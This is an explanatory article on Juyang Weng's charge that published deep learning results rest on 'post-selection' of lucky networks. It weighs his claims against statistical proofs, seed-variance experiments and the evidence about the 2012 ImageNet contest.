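# Juyang Weng's charge that deep learning results rest on "post-selection"

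## What Weng alleges

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses artificial neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure changes the weights step by step until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Since 2020 the computer scientist Juyang Weng has argued that most published results in the field rest on misconduct. Weng alleges that researchers train many networks for the same task, compare their scores, and publish the best score without reporting the others. Weng calls the choosing "post-selection" and the practice as a whole cheating and hiding.

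To explain the practice to lay readers, Weng compares it to a lottery. One version appears in *Data Deletions in AI Papers in Nature since 2015* (Weng 2021), a complaint to the journal that he revised until 2023. In it, the people behind a lottery scheme announce that their method has won $1 million. They conceal that they bought 2 million tickets at $1 each, which means the scheme lost $1 million and the average ticket returned 50 cents. The winning numbers are also no more likely than any others to win the next draw. Each ticket stands for a trained network, the draw for the data on which researchers compare their networks, and the next draw for the cases that a later user will meet.

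Weng's lottery analogy combines three claims that should be judged separately: that the best score is too optimistic, that the network behind it is no better than the average of those trained alongside it, and that publishing only the best score is misconduct. The best score can be too optimistic even if the chosen network is better than the others, and neither an optimistic score nor an average network makes a publication dishonest by itself. A winning lottery ticket is no better than the rest because tickets differ only in luck. A trained network may be better for other reasons, so by comparing it to a ticket Weng assumes the second claim, which he has to prove.

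Weng taught at Michigan State University from 1992 to 2021. In the 1990s, he built Cresceptron with Narendra Ahuja and Thomas Huang, a neural network that added neurons as it learned to recognise objects in images. He and his students later built the Developmental Networks, which he presents as free of post-selection. He also has a stake in this alternative as founder and president of GENISAMA, a start-up that aims to provide wearable learning systems for vision, hearing and language, according to his CV (Weng 2025).

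That stake is visible in his first complaint to *Nature*, *Report to Nature about Research Misconducts via Post-Selections Using Test Sets* (Weng, 2021), which moves from the accusations to the merits of Developmental Networks within a few paragraphs. In such a network the neurons compete, and only the few that best match an input respond to it. According to *Post-Selections in AI and How to Avoid Them* (Weng, 2021), different random starting points then lead to the same network, or nearly the same, which would leave nothing to choose among. This doesn't make the charge wrong, but it is a reason to look hard at any premise that counts against the usual methods and not against his own.

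### An example with 20 networks

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 photographs of animals, each labeled with the correct name. It puts 8,000 in a fit set, 1,000 in a validation set and 1,000 in a test set. Training adjusts each network's weights to fit the data in the fit set (most authors call this the training set, as Weng did in 2021). The laboratory uses the validation set to compare the trained networks and choose among them. It should not use the test set until it has made all its choices, so that the error on that set is a fair estimate of the error on new photographs.

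Training normally starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the random seed. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds end with different weights, and usually with somewhat different errors. Hyperparameters are settings that are not fitted during training, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Suppose the laboratory tries five combinations of hyperparameters with four seeds each. It now has 20 networks, whose errors on the validation set range from 4% to 9% and average 6%.

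The laboratory could publish any of several numbers. One is the 4%, which makes the winner look better than it is, because a network can come first partly through luck with these particular 1,000 photographs. The size of that exaggeration is the selection bias. The laboratory could instead run the winner once on the test set and publish the result, say 5%. This figure has no selection bias, because the test photographs played no part in the choice. Or it could run all 20 networks on the test set and publish the lowest error as a test result. That figure has selection bias, because the laboratory used the test photographs to choose which error to publish.

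Weng's own examples involve many more networks. Training with *k* hyperparameter settings and *n* seeds for each produces *kn* networks. Ten hyperparameters with three trial values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 settings, and 20 seeds for each setting bring the total to about 1.2 million networks. This total is the number of possible combinations, not evidence that any laboratory trained a network for every one. In the first complaint to *Nature*, Weng inferred some 20 billion networks behind a paper that, by his account, had vaguely mentioned 20.

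### Post-selection and the two misconducts

Under the 2021 definition, post-selection is the choice, by a program or a person, of one system from several trained ones according to their errors on the validation set or the test set. Weng separates post-selection using validation sets (PSUVS) from post-selection using test sets (PSUTS). As Weng first defined them, each meant finding the lowest of the *kn* errors and reporting only that one. In the example, the laboratory that publishes the 4% commits PSUVS, and the one that publishes the lowest of 20 test errors commits PSUTS.

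A laboratory that publishes the 5% seems to do neither, but Weng's rule about who may hold the test data still brings it under the charge. *Misconduct in Post-Selections and Deep Learning* (Weng, 2024), the fullest statement of the charge, requires an independent agency to keep the test set and conduct the test. If the researchers hold it themselves, Weng writes, the validation set and the test set "become equivalent", and PSUVS and PSUTS become the same thing. Anyone who works with a public data set holds the test data, so the rule covers nearly everyone, including a researcher who looked at the test set once, at the end. Holding the data makes misuse possible but is not evidence of it, and a good deal of Weng's case depends on treating it as evidence.

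The two misconducts are, in the wording of 2024, "cheating in the absence of a test" and "hiding bad-looking data".

Weng (2022) gives his reasoning for the word "cheating" as a short proof in *On "Deep Learning" Misconduct*. He defines training as ending only when it has produced a complete system, one that returns the required answer to any new input. Ten thousand networks, each with its own answer, are not yet such a system, so the step that cuts them down to a few is still part of training. The data that guided this step are therefore training data, and the error on those data is a training error, whatever it is called. This reasoning is sound, and for test sets it restates an old rule that data used to choose a model cannot also be used to test it. But Weng concludes that almost all the deep learning methods he cites "were not tested at all", which also requires that the researchers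 really did choose their models on the test set, and the proof cannot establish that.

Hiding means not reporting the results of the other 19 networks. A reader who sees only the 4% cannot tell whether the others had errors of 4.1% or 40%, or how much the method depends on a lucky start. In a comment to NIST, the US standards agency, Weng compares the researcher to a teacher who reports the highest score of a class on a standard English test and deletes all the others, which is why he uses the phrase "data deletion". He asks authors to report at least the average error over all the networks they trained, and preferably also the lowest, the highest and the three quartiles. The laboratory above would then report its average of 6% and the range from 4% to 9%.

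The teacher comparison works well when a paper makes a claim about a training method, since anyone who uses the method again will draw a new seed and get a roughly typical result. It works less well when a laboratory offers one finished network, as a school sends one pupil to a competition, because the buyer wants to know how well that particular network will do. Weng argues that it will do about as well as the average, a claim he calls the Lost-Luck theorem, so for him the distinction makes no difference.

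In the 2022 paper, Weng writes that hiding and cheating describe the nature of the actions. He says he does not claim that the authors meant to hide or cheat, because he cannot prove what they were thinking. The complaint of June 2021 was less restrained and called a celebrated image-recognition result "likely fraudulent".

### How the charge grew

Weng says he first made the allegation in a YouTube video on June 4, 2020. In its title he asked whether the Turing Award had gone to fraud. The 2018 award, the highest prize in computing, had gone to Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, so his charge was aimed at the field's founders from the start.

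Two conference papers followed in July and August 2021, adding the vocabulary and a theory of luck. *Post-Selections in AI and How to Avoid Them* is their longer version. Weng distinguishes luck in how the data are split into fit and test sets, in the random starting weights, and in the hyperparameters. The standard statistical remedy for luck in the split is cross-validation, which means dividing the data into, say, ten parts, training ten times with a different part held out each time, and averaging the ten errors. Weng proposed the same averaging for starting weights and hyperparameters.

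Whether this proposal was already an established rule matters, because an author can hardly break a rule that did not exist. In his complaint of June 2021, Weng told *Nature* that the "well-known cross-validation procedure" requires the average over all the networks trained. The long paper of the same year, however, describes the checks on starting weights and hyperparameters as "new for neural networks". By 2024 he called the wider procedure "general cross-validation" and presented it as his own extension of traditional cross-validation. The papers are more accurate than the complaint on this point, because ordinary cross-validation averages over splits of the data and does not by itself require averaging over every candidate model.

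Weng's tone in 2021 also varied with the audience. In the long paper he wrote mostly of protocol flaws that "may result in misleading results", while in the complaint he alleged gross violations of research ethics. His early criticism was mostly of selection on test sets, but he already held that *any* post-selection is technically flawed, including selection on validation sets. He applied this to evolutionary methods, in which researchers breed a population of networks and often report only the fittest.

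In 2022 Weng began to use the language of misconduct in his papers as well as in the complaints. Weng (2022), a theoretical paper first posted that August, and *On "Deep Learning" Misconduct*, from a conference in December, accuse deep learning of "data deletion" and of testing on training data. The new technical element was a pair of deliberately useless classifiers that store the data and guess labels until their errors on the validation and test sets fall to zero. The simpler of the two is called the Pure-Guess Nearest Neighbor, or PGNN. The classifiers show what unlimited selection could achieve in principle, but not what any laboratory did, and the August paper places the evidence that misconduct took place "beyond the scope of this paper". The December paper names AlexNet, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold among its targets, and repeats an allegation that people behind the Go program AlphaGo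 chose among several networks during a match.

Weng's conference paper of January 2024, *Is "Deep Learning" Fraudulent in Statistics?*, extends the charge to the Transformer, which is the network design behind most language models, to the chatbots ChatGPT and Bard, and to AlphaDev, a system that searches for faster algorithms. Weng's statistical complaint is that post-selection uses the smallest of a set of random numbers where it should use their mean. As in 2022, he leaves out the detailed evidence, this time remarking that a court should hear it.

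*Misconduct in Post-Selections and Deep Learning*, from the same year, broadens the charge the most. Weng had typically accused researchers who trained many networks from random seeds or ran a large automatic search. He now includes those who tune a hyperparameter by hand. He argues that the best value of, say, the learning rate depends on which examples landed in the fit and validation sets. Because those examples are a random sample, the tuned value is random too, and choosing the best of several values is, in his view, choosing the luckiest. He names large language models among the many systems at fault on this ground, and exempts only the few methods that train a single system. He also argues that cross-validation over data splits does not excuse post-selection, in reply to an investigative report by the Association for Computing Machinery, which gives the Turing Award. He reads the report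 as implying that cross-validation might excuse it.

Weng includes hand-tuning in the charge, so it covers a student who tries three learning rates and reports the best. It has become an objection to choosing models by their measured error at all, as most applied machine learning does. The early form, aimed at people who choose the best model on the test set and present that result as a test, was far narrower and much easier to defend.

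Others had joined the discussion by then. In its February issue, CDS Newsletters (2024) carried several contributions on post-selection, including material on Hongxiang Qiu's piece "Validation Error with Post-Selection Present is Downward Biased for Test Error". That title contains the claim that the best validation score is too optimistic, but neither of Weng's stronger claims. *The Luckiest Network Gives the Average Error on Disjoint Tests* (2024), an experimental companion to Weng's theoretical work, followed in June. The claim in its title is that the chosen network is no better than average.

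There is little evidence of Weng's position since then. The CV Weng updated in May 2025 lists a 2024 journal article called "Conscious Learning without Post-Selection Misconduct" and still promotes Developmental Networks as the better approach. This suggests that Weng's position has not changed, though the CV adds no argument for it.

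## Does the best network on validation data do better on new data?

A network's true error is the share of mistakes it would make on an endless supply of new cases from the same source as the validation data. Its validation score estimates this from a limited sample. Weng claims that the score of the network with the best validation result is too optimistic, meaning that it suggests a lower error than that network's true error. This has a short proof. He also claims that this network is no better than average, meaning that its true error is no lower than is typical of the networks it was chosen from. This is true in some cases and badly wrong in others.

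### Why the winning score is too low

Hongxiang Qiu, a biostatistician at Michigan State University, proved the first claim in IEEE CDS Newsletters (2024). He assumes that the fit, validation and test cases are independent draws from one source. A researcher trains *K* networks on the fit set, picks the one with the lowest validation error, and reports that error as if it came from a test. Qiu takes the trained networks as given and averages over all the validation sets that the researcher might have drawn:

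1. On any validation set, the lowest of the *K* errors is no higher than the error of network *j*, whichever network *j* is.
2. The average of the lowest error over all validation sets is therefore no higher than the average error of network *j*.
3. The researcher trained network *j* without the validation set, so its average validation error equals its true error.
4. This holds for every *j*, including the network with the lowest true error.

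Writing *e*ⱼ(V) for the error of network *j* on validation set V, and *e*ⱼ for its true error, the result is

E[minⱼ *e*ⱼ(V)] ≤ minⱼ *e*ⱼ.

The expected minimum score cannot exceed the minimum expected score. Since the winner's true error is at least as high as the lowest true error, the winner's score on average underestimates its own true error too. Qiu argues that step 3 does not apply directly to the winner, even though it also learned from the fit set alone, because the validation set determines which network wins.

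The bias is zero only if one network does at least as well as all the others on practically every case. This happens if all the networks are identical, or if only one of them works. Qiu's example of the second is a search over step sizes (the learning rate) in which 0.01 gives a reasonable network and every other candidate is so large, such as 1000, that training diverges. He expects such cases to be rare. One validation photograph that the winner gets wrong and another network gets right is enough to show that the bias is not zero.

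Qiu adds that he has not shown how large the bias is, and that it may shrink to zero as the data grow. So if a laboratory reports the validation error of its best network, that figure is too low on average, but the gap could be 5 points or 0.05.

### How large the exaggeration can get

Weng answers that it has no limit, and he demonstrates this with PGNN, the classifier that stores the data and guesses labels until they are all right. With *l* possible labels and *k* images, one attempt gets every label right with probability 1/*l*ᵏ, so the probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − 1/*l*ᵏ)ⁿ. This goes to zero as *n* grows, and Weng concludes that PGNN reaches zero error in "finite but unbounded" time.

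PGNN simplifies Nearest Neighbor With Threshold (NNWT), a classifier from the August 2022 paper published as *Why Deep Learning's Performance Data Are Misleading* (Weng, 2023). NNWT copies the label of the most similar stored image if that image is close enough, and guesses otherwise. It needs fewer guesses than PGNN, but the proof is the same.

The proof is correct, but it allows PGNN an absurd amount of time. With 10 labels and 10,000 images, PGNN needs about 10^10,000 attempts on average. If it stopped after 10,000 attempts, its best set of guesses would get about 11.2% of the labels right, compared with 10% for a typical set. PGNN is also an odd example of a useless classifier, because once it has guessed every label correctly, it is an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier and will do as well on new images as that method usually does on the task.

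For realistic numbers of networks, a standard result limits the exaggeration. Hoeffding's inequality covers one network that the researcher fixed before seeing the *n* validation images: the probability that its score is more than *t* away from its true error is at most 2exp(−2*nt*²). For *N* such networks, the probability that any of them is that far off is at most *N* times as large, which is called the union bound. Setting the total to 5% and solving for *t* gives

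*t* = √(ln(2*N*/0.05) / 2*n*).

For 10,000 networks and 50,000 validation images, *t* is about 1.1 percentage points. With 95% probability, all 10,000 scores are within 1.1 points of their true values, and the winner's true error is within 2.3 points of the lowest true error among them. *t* grows slowly with the number of networks because it depends on the logarithm of that number. Even the 20 billion networks that Weng once inferred behind a single paper would raise *t* only to 1.7 points. For PGNN's 10^10,000 attempts on 10,000 images, the formula gives more than 100 points, which sets no limit on the error, so PGNN does not contradict the bound.

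The bound holds only if the researcher fixed the networks in advance. In practice, people look at the scores and then decide what to try next. A cleverer guesser than PGNN could use the scores to change the label of one image at a time, keeping each change that improves the score. With 10 labels, it needs at most nine changes per image, so it reaches a perfect score on 10,000 images after at most 90,000 scorings. Someone adjusting a learning rate in response to the scores has far less control over individual answers, but the simple bound doesn't cover that tuning either. Measuring how much harm such tuning does in practice takes experiments, such as those with new test sets for ImageNet.

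### Whether cross-validation would catch PGNN

Weng argues in *Misconduct in Post-Selections and Deep Learning* that cross-validation does not excuse post-selection, and he has a point about ordinary cross-validation. A researcher who compares candidates by their cross-validated errors and reports the lowest is still reporting a minimum, and a program that has correctly guessed the labels in every part of the data gets a perfect score.

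Nested cross-validation is designed to deal with this. The researcher sets aside one part of the data, the outer part, and makes every choice using the rest, with as many inner splits as needed. The researcher then tests the chosen network once on the outer part, repeats the process with each part in turn, and averages the outer errors. PGNN would fail here because it could not check its guesses against the outer labels, so its outer error would be that of a nearest-neighbour classifier. NNWT would do worse on images far from any stored one, because it would guess their labels at random and, with 10 labels, be wrong 90% of the time.

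Weng nevertheless has a theorem that both programs reach zero error under nested cross-validation. He assumes that the author has all the data, and he lets the programs guess the outer labels until they get them right. But this uses the outer data for selection, so the procedure is no longer nested cross-validation. Weng has shown that someone who holds the labels can break the rules of the procedure. That is a good argument for having an outsider run the test, but it does not make the procedure statistically invalid when people follow it.

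### The Lost-Luck theorem

Nothing in Qiu's proof implies that the networks are equally good. For that Weng has the Lost-Luck theorem, which he derives in four steps:

1. If a quantity takes the values *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ with probabilities *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ, the single guess with the smallest expected squared error is the mean, Σ*P*ᵢ*e*ᵢ.
2. "In the absence of further information", every network is equally likely, so *P*ᵢ = 1/*n* and the best guess is the plain average of the *n* validation errors.
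3. Hyperparameters count as random too, even hand-tuned ones, because the best value depends on a random sample of data.
4. The average is therefore the best estimate of the future error of every network, and the winner has the same expected future error as all the others.

The first step is a textbook fact. The second is reasonable for someone who must predict the error of a network drawn blindly from the *n*. But the researcher knows the winner's score, which is further information unless the networks are all equally good, and that is what Weng set out to prove. The third step doesn't help, because although chance may well decide which learning rate comes out on top, each trained network has its own true error, and these errors can differ.

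The fourth step also makes a plain logical error. The average height of a class is the best single guess for a pupil picked at random, but that doesn't mean the pupils are all equally tall.

Qiu's step sizes make a good test of the Lost-Luck theorem. Suppose that the network trained with a step size of 0.01 has a true error of 5%, and that the network trained with a step size of 1000 guesses at random among 10 labels, so its error is 90%. According to the theorem, both have an expected future error of about 47.5%. Nobody who had seen their validation scores would believe this. Weng doesn't consistently believe it either, since he expects NNWT and PGNN to do badly on new data, which would make them worse than the networks they beat on validation data.

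Weng also makes an exception to his theorem when something is known about "abstraction and invariance" inside a network. He says that his Developmental Networks have abstraction and that the usual kind do not. He would therefore accept a network's design as evidence that it will do better than others, but not its measured error on thousands of validation images, and he gives no reason for the difference.

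### When the winner's lead is real

The winner keeps more of its lead on new data when the networks' true error rates vary more relative to the noise in their scores. As a hypothetical example, suppose a laboratory trains 20 networks with an average true error of 20% and scores them on 10,000 validation images. Random sampling of the images adds noise to each score with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10,000), or 0.4 percentage points. Suppose also that the true errors and the noise are normally distributed, and that the noise is independent between networks. If the true errors have a standard deviation of *τ* points, the scores have one of √(*τ*² + 0.4²). The lowest of 20 normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the winner leads the average network by 1.87√(*τ*² + 0.4²) points on average. On new data, it keeps on average a fraction *τ*²/(*τ*² + 0.4²) of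 that lead.

If *τ* is 0.1, the winner scores about 19.2% and its true error is about 19.95%. Only 6% of its lead over the average was real, and Weng's average of 20% is a far better forecast than the winner's own score. If *τ* is 1, the winner scores about 18.0% and its true error is about 18.3%. In that case 86% of the lead was real, and the average is off by 1.7 points while the winner's score is off by 0.3. The assumption of independent noise makes selection look slightly worse than it is, because in practice all the networks are scored on the same images, and a hard batch raises every score without changing the ranking.

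So the Lost-Luck theorem is nearly right if the networks hardly differ and wrong if they differ a lot. Researchers can measure how much real networks differ.

Xiang Wu of Nanjing University of Science and Technology tested this in the same issue of IEEE CDS Newsletters. He trained 30 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each combined a convolutional network, which processes images, with an LSTM, which keeps track of sequences. The networks had to steer a simulated walker along a pavement using two cameras and GPS directions, stopping at red lights and avoiding obstacles. After 20 epochs (passes through the fit set), Wu picked the network with the lowest validation error. Its test error stayed close to the average of all 30, sometimes above and sometimes below.

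This result agrees with Weng's claim, but it is weak evidence. It covers one winning network on one validation set and one test set, and a single winner can land near the average even if selection usually helps. Comparing the validation and test errors of all 30 networks would have been more informative. The test scenes also contained objects that were absent from training. Because Wu varied only the seed, the experiment doesn't test the selection of hyperparameters. Wu is also not independent of Weng, because the two co-wrote *The Luckiest Network Gives the Average Error on Disjoint Tests*, which describes the same kind of experiment, and earlier papers about Developmental Networks.

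Weng called this the first experiment in AI to give a post-selected system a new test, but *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) did so more than a decade earlier. It picked the network with the lowest validation error and then ran it on the test set.

A much larger experiment appeared a year before Wu's. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, Jordan (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using 60,000 different seeds for each of four training lengths. He split the 10,000 test images into halves and found that, after 64 epochs of training, networks that did well on one half hardly did better than average on the other. The best network on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter beat the average by only 0.02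 points.

Jordan also estimated how much the true accuracies differ. After long training, a network that gets one image wrong is almost no more or less likely to get another wrong. For example, 36.2% of the networks recognised one image and 60.7% recognised another. If the two were independent, 21.97% would recognise both, and 21.83% did. Independent mistakes produce a predictable spread in the scores even if all the networks are equally good, so only the spread beyond that reflects real differences. The table gives his estimates for CIFAR-10 and for two sizes of the language model BERT. He made 1,000 versions of each size by training it further on a task with pairs of sentences. The last column is calculated from his figures and corresponds to the fraction of the lead that is real in the example above.

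| Networks differing only in seed | Standard deviation of test scores (points) | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy (points) | Real share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.15 | 0.033 | 5% |
| BERT, smaller version | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT, larger version | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

For fully trained image networks, then, Weng is close to right about seeds. On ImageNet, Jordan found a similarly small true spread of 0.034 points. David Picard had found a gap of 0.5 points between the best and worst of 50 seeds on ImageNet in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), according to Le and Cao's *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026). Given Jordan's result, most of such a gap is probably luck with the particular images. But for the larger BERT, picking the best of several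 runs, as Jesse Dodge and colleagues recommended in 2020, does give a better network.

Hyperparameters can affect accuracy far more than seeds do. When Jordan removed data augmentation, the practice of randomly flipping and shifting the training images, mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.4% to 87.5%, a drop about 200 times the true spread between seeds. The Lost-Luck theorem fails most clearly here, because a laboratory that compared the two settings on a few thousand validation images would pick the better one almost every time, and that setting would also do better on new images.

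More recent work has found large differences between seeds in language models too. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained Llama-2 on data with 40% of the labels deliberately made wrong. With one seed the model did as well as before, with another it lost 11%, and with a third it collapsed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question benchmark. Independent mistakes on single questions could not produce a spread that large, so some of those runs were probably better than others.

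Le and Cao measured the share of images for which a program can prove that no tiny change to the pixels would alter the network's answer. Among ten networks trained on handwritten digits, the standard deviation of this share was up to 28.9 percentage points, while that of accuracy was only 0.057. The networks' scores on this measure for one half of the images correlated with their scores for the other half at above 0.96. For photographs of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31, so Le and Cao warn against simply choosing the best seed.

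Hardly anyone can check this for the largest language models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls retraining them with different seeds too expensive, and instead uses the variation between the last checkpoints saved in a single training run.

### The MNIST comparison

Weng makes one numerical comparison that seems to show how far the average falls short of the best. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, he contrasts an average error of 12%, taken from *BEAN* (Gao, Ascoli and Zhao, 2021), with the "luckiest" error of 0.23% on the MNIST website. The first is over 52 times the second. In 2024 he cited the same paper as a sign that deep learning would look "uselessly bad" if authors reported averages.

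The two numbers come from different tasks. The 12% comes from an experiment on learning from very little data, in which Gao and colleagues trained each network on ten images per digit, 100 in all. When they used the full training data, their networks had an average error of between 1.6% and 1.9% over 20 random starts. The 0.23% comes from *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012). It is the error of a committee rather than one lucky network, obtained by averaging the predictions of several networks trained on differently processed images. The amount of training data therefore accounts for a factor of about seven in Weng's 52. The remaining factor of about seven is the difference between single networks of a simpler kind and a committee of deep ones, so neither factor measures the effect of selection.

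The BEAN paper contains a small check on selection. Gao and colleagues used 10,000 validation images to choose the strength of their method, and compared validation and test errors over 20 runs of the ten-images-per-digit experiment. The test errors were about half a point lower on average, when they should have been higher if the choice had inflated the validation scores much. The test digits may have been easier, since the same network without the method also did 0.3 points better on them, but the results show no sign of the collapse that Weng predicts.

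## The evidence offered on ImageNet and AlphaGo

Statistics can show how much selection might inflate a result, but establishing whether a particular team chose its networks on the test set requires evidence of what the team did. Most of Weng's evidence concerns the 2012 ImageNet contest, whose result persuaded many computer vision researchers to take up deep learning. He makes a similar accusation about the Go program AlphaGo, but with much weaker evidence.

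### What the ImageNet team reported

ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs. In the 2012 contest, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and its answer counted as an error only if none of the five was right. According to ImageNet's page for the contest, the organisers supplied 1.2 million photographs for training and collected another 150,000 for evaluation. They released a random 50,000 of these with labels, as the validation set, and the other 100,000 without labels, as the test set.

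Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won by a wide margin. Weng's charge is against the 2017 reprint of their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), which describes the network now called AlexNet. It gives these error rates:

| System | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
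| One network | 18.2% | not given |
| Five networks, predictions averaged | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| One network, first trained on all of ImageNet | 16.6% | not given |
| Seven networks, predictions averaged | 15.4% | 15.3% |
| Runner-up | not given | 26.2% |

The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks for each photograph, rather than relying on a single lucky network. The team had first trained two of the seven on the whole ImageNet collection of 15 million images. The paper also reports the higher error of a single network, which a team that wanted to show only its best number would have left out.

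Weng has a better case on what the paper omits. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that, because the test labels were not public, they "cannot report test error rates for all the models that we tried". They don't say how many they tried, and they give no average over random seeds. The file names of their two entries on ImageNet's 2012 results page seem to list the networks by number, up to 146. If these numbers count training runs, the team trained far more networks than it entered, which would be stronger support for the charge of hiding results than the evidence Weng gives.

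The paper discloses some selection on validation data. The team used a validation set to choose four constants in one type of layer, and it lowered the learning rate whenever the validation error stopped improving. It also did most of its experiments on data from the 2010 contest, for which the test labels were public. The team had only its own discipline to keep those labels from influencing its choices, so its 17.0% test error on the 2010 data is more open to suspicion than the 2012 result, which is the one Weng's evidence is about.

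### A gap of a tenth of a point

Weng presents what he calls "direct evidence" in *A Report to CACM on Data Deletions by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton* (Weng, 2021), a complaint to *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine that reprinted the paper. He points out that the seven-network entry had a lower error on the test set (15.3%) than on the validation set (15.4%). If the team had selected on the validation set, he reasons, the validation error should have been lower. He concludes that the team was "extremely unlikely" to have selected on the validation set instead of the test set.

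He is right about the direction of the bias, but the gap is too small to show anything. Two samples of photographs give slightly different error rates even if nobody has selected on either. For a system with a true error of about 15.3%, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.153 × 0.847 × (1/50,000 + 1/100,000)) ≈ 0.2 percentage points.

The official test error was 15.315%, about 0.085 points below the validation error, which is less than half a standard error. Without any selection, the test error would be lower by at least this much about one time in three. Weng suggests that the validation set may have been easier, but the organisers drew it at random from the same 150,000 photographs as the test set. Selection on the test set should also have lowered the test error of the five-network entry, but that entry had the same error on both sets to one decimal place.

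In his later complaint to *Nature*, Weng asks how a civil court would judge the gap on a "preponderance of evidence". If the errors are roughly normal, a gap of *z* standard errors is at most exp(*z*²/2) times as likely with selection on the test set as without any selection, whatever the size of the bias. Here *z* is 0.43, so the gap can raise the odds of test-set selection by a factor of at most 1.1. If tuning had already lowered the validation error by 0.1 points, the factor would be about 1.6. Neither factor would persuade a court that had no other evidence.

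Weng also argues that the team could have found its luckiest networks on the 2011 contest data and carried their luck over to 2012. He bases this on the two networks that were first trained on ImageNet's "Fall 2011 release". That release is the full collection of 22,000 categories, not the 2011 contest data. ImageNet's organizers also promised in the 2012 call for entries that the validation and test images would come only from a newly collected set. The argument also contradicts Weng's own theory, since his lottery analogy depends on luck in one draw not carrying over to the next.

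### Whether the team could have known the answers

Weng's stronger points concern the opportunity teams had to label the test photographs by hand. The organisers released the photographs on July 10, 2012, and accepted entries until September 30, which left 82 days to do it. The contest page contains no rule against labelling them by hand.

Weng offers no witness, file or message to show that the ImageNet winners labelled the test set by hand. In his first complaint to *Nature*, he "predicts" that they did, because he believes that networks of their kind cannot generalise well enough to win honestly. He thus uses his theory as evidence of cheating, then uses the alleged cheating to explain away a result that counts against the theory.

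Hand-labelling the test set would also have been of little use for post-selection, because the team already had 50,000 labelled validation photographs from the same source, enough to tell good networks from bad ones. To gain much more, it would have had to train on the test labels or submit them as its own predictions. A team that started with the runner-up's error of 26.2% and replaced some answers with perfect hand labels, without knowing which answers were wrong, would have had to label about 42% of the test set, or 42,000 photographs, to reach 15.3%. At a minute each, this would take 700 hours, which is possible in 82 days. But it would be fraud, not the selection of a lucky network, and it would have left the test error far below the validation error unless the team falsified both. The two errors were nearly equal, as one would expect from an honest entry, although Weng treats this as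 suspicious.

Other researchers could also check the method, because Krizhevsky and colleagues published their software for training such networks. By their account, most of computer vision switched to deep networks within a year or two. By 2015 the error rate had fallen by a further factor of three. This would be hard to explain if the original improvement had come from hand-written answers.

Weng also claims that the teams did not even need to label the photographs, because ImageNet had offered an evaluation server since January 26, 2012. He suggests that a simple script could have extracted all the test labels from it. The contest page does give that date, but the year is almost certainly a misprint for 2013. The notice appears between one from December 2012 and one from March 2013, and the organisers did not announce the contest until May 2012. The notice also invites users to evaluate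 their results "against the competition entries", a phrase Weng omits from his quotation, and there were no such entries in January 2012. The server therefore seems to have opened about four months after the deadline. In 2014, the test server opened on the day the organisers released the results, according to ImageNet's page for that year's contest.

The script would not have been easy to run either. ImageNet's May 2015 announcement gives a limit of two submissions a week. In June 2015, ImageNet reported that a team from Baidu had evaded the limit by using at least 30 accounts. If the server returns one error rate for 100,000 photographs, each submission yields less than 17 bits of information. The labels contain about a million bits, so extracting them all would take about 60,000 submissions, or more than 500 years at the permitted rate. A few extra submissions could help a team choose between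 networks, which is a good reason for the limit, but they could not reveal the labels.

Hinton replied to Weng once on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers. Weng quotes him as writing that the test set "was only known to the people who ran the competition". Weng objects that the teams had the photographs for more than two months. They did, but selecting on the test set requires labels, which the organisers withheld. The documentation for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, still describes the 2012 test set as having no public labels.

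Weng also writes that Hinton "admitted" in this reply that the team had reported its "luckiest" network. This is Weng's interpretation, since he quotes no such statement from Hinton, and the sentence he quotes is about who knew the test set.

### Whether luck could explain the lead

Suppose the winners had been no better than the runner-up and had simply been lucky with the test photographs. A standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits how likely this is. If a system has a true error of *p*, the probability that its error on *n* independent photographs is *q* or lower is at most exp(−*nD*), where

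*D* = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

With *p* = 0.262, *q* = 0.153 and *n* = 100,000, *D* is about 0.034 and the probability is below 10^−1,400. Trying 20 billion such systems would raise it by a factor of only 2 × 10^10.

A more realistic worry is that selection exaggerated a real lead. Suppose that the file names do count training runs and that the team somehow had the test labels. It could then have scored every group of seven among the 146 networks, some 240 billion groups, and entered the best. As long as the networks had not trained on the test labels, the bound from the previous section puts that group's test error within about 1.2 points of its true error with 95% probability, compared with a lead of 10.9 points over the runner-up.

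Experiments with random seeds also suggest that luck has small effects. The blog post *Optimal Seeds* quotes Picard, who tried 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10 and found a difference of close to 2 points between the best and the worst. Picking a seed could therefore decide a close contest, but the ImageNet contest was not close.

### New photographs for ImageNet

Even if the 2012 result was honest, later researchers could have collectively overfit to the benchmark. They compared many networks on the same ImageNet photographs, usually the 50,000 validation images, because the test labels were not public. Each new paper could build on whatever had scored well before, so this could happen even if no single author tried many networks.

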